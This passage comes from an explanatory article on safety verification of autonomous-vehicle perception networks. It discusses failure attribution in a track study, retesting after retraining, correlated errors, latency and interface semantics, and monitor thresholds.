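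The track study similarly traced the car's failures to individual components by replaying Apollo's internal data. The researchers attributed one of the six unsafe runs to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. In the perception case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. This analysis doesn't show how much each component contributed to the difference between simulation and reality.

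Testing components separately can miss errors that arise only when they work together. Hard braking tips a car forward and changes the camera's view. If engineers test the camera at a steady speed and the brakes without the camera, both may pass, even though the camera's distance estimates are wrong during braking. To find that error, engineers would have to test the two together on a real car.

### After a network is retrained

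When the network changes, engineers need only retest it against its worst-case contract, provided the interface and operating conditions stay the same and the safety argument relies on nothing else about the network. The proofs about the controller and the vehicle remain valid. The test needs new images, for the same reason that a controller chosen from many candidates needs fresh test runs.

Engineers have more to recheck if another result depends on how the errors are distributed. The camera described earlier missed an obstacle in 2% of images, and two misses in a row caused a crash. If the misses were independent, the crash probability was 0.04%. Suppose a retrained network misses only 1%, but always twice in a row. The crash probability is then 1%, which is 25 times as high, even though the network misses half as often.

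| What changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The network's weights, where the argument uses only its contract | The network's contract |
| The pattern of errors, where the argument uses error tables or simulated stages | The tables, the stages that use the network, and later stages whose starting states may change |
| The operating conditions, for example to include night driving | Every contract that assumes daylight, and the composition |
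| The units, timing or reference point of the output | The contracts on both sides of the interface, and the composition |
| Confidence scores that a monitor uses | The alarm threshold and the rates of missed and false alarms |

Zheng and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds by testing near known failures, and stress that this provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' monitor has separate weights for each controller, so after retraining one controller, engineers can relearn only the monitor's weights for that controller.

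### When an output changes its meaning

A retrained network can also pass its test and still make the car unsafe. Suppose the new network is larger and takes 0.2 s longer to produce an estimate. The test compares each estimate with the true distance when the camera took the image, and no estimate is more than 1 m too high. But by the time the controller receives the estimate, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 4 m closer to the obstacle. The total overestimate can therefore reach 5 m, which exceeds the 4.67 m the design tolerates. The car could stop as little as 1.67 m from the obstacle.

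Zheng and colleagues argue that contracts are insufficient if interfaces don't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. They are particularly concerned with foundation models, large general-purpose models that can turn camera images into descriptions of objects and their relations. If such a model leaves a pedestrian out of its description, a planner can reason correctly from the description and still choose a path that hits the pedestrian. They want each interface to specify units, coordinates, timing and uncertainty, and to be able to report "unknown". Otherwise, a planner might treat "no pedestrian detected" as "no pedestrian present".

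The earlier studies contain mismatches of this kind. The track study measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but 0.95 m from the side. The 2.5 m limit therefore meant a gap of 0.4 m in front of the car and 1.55 m beside it, before subtracting the pedestrian's width, so some violations were not near-collisions. In the highway study, the model treated cars as points while the simulator gave them length and width, so Goyal and colleagues had to redefine what counted as a car ahead.

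Engineers can prevent many of these mistakes by writing contracts more carefully. A guarantee that the reading is at most 1 m above the true distance *when the controller uses it* would have ruled out the slower network. Zheng and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against incomplete contracts. Establishing that a model's description matches the road is harder, and they accept that engineers will still have to test this where nobody can prove it. Adding uncertainty estimates to the interface helps only if they are reliable, which is the difficulty practitioners reported with confidence scores. The agenda presents no experiment with the complete scheme, so it does not show how many failures the extra checks would prevent or how much work they would add.
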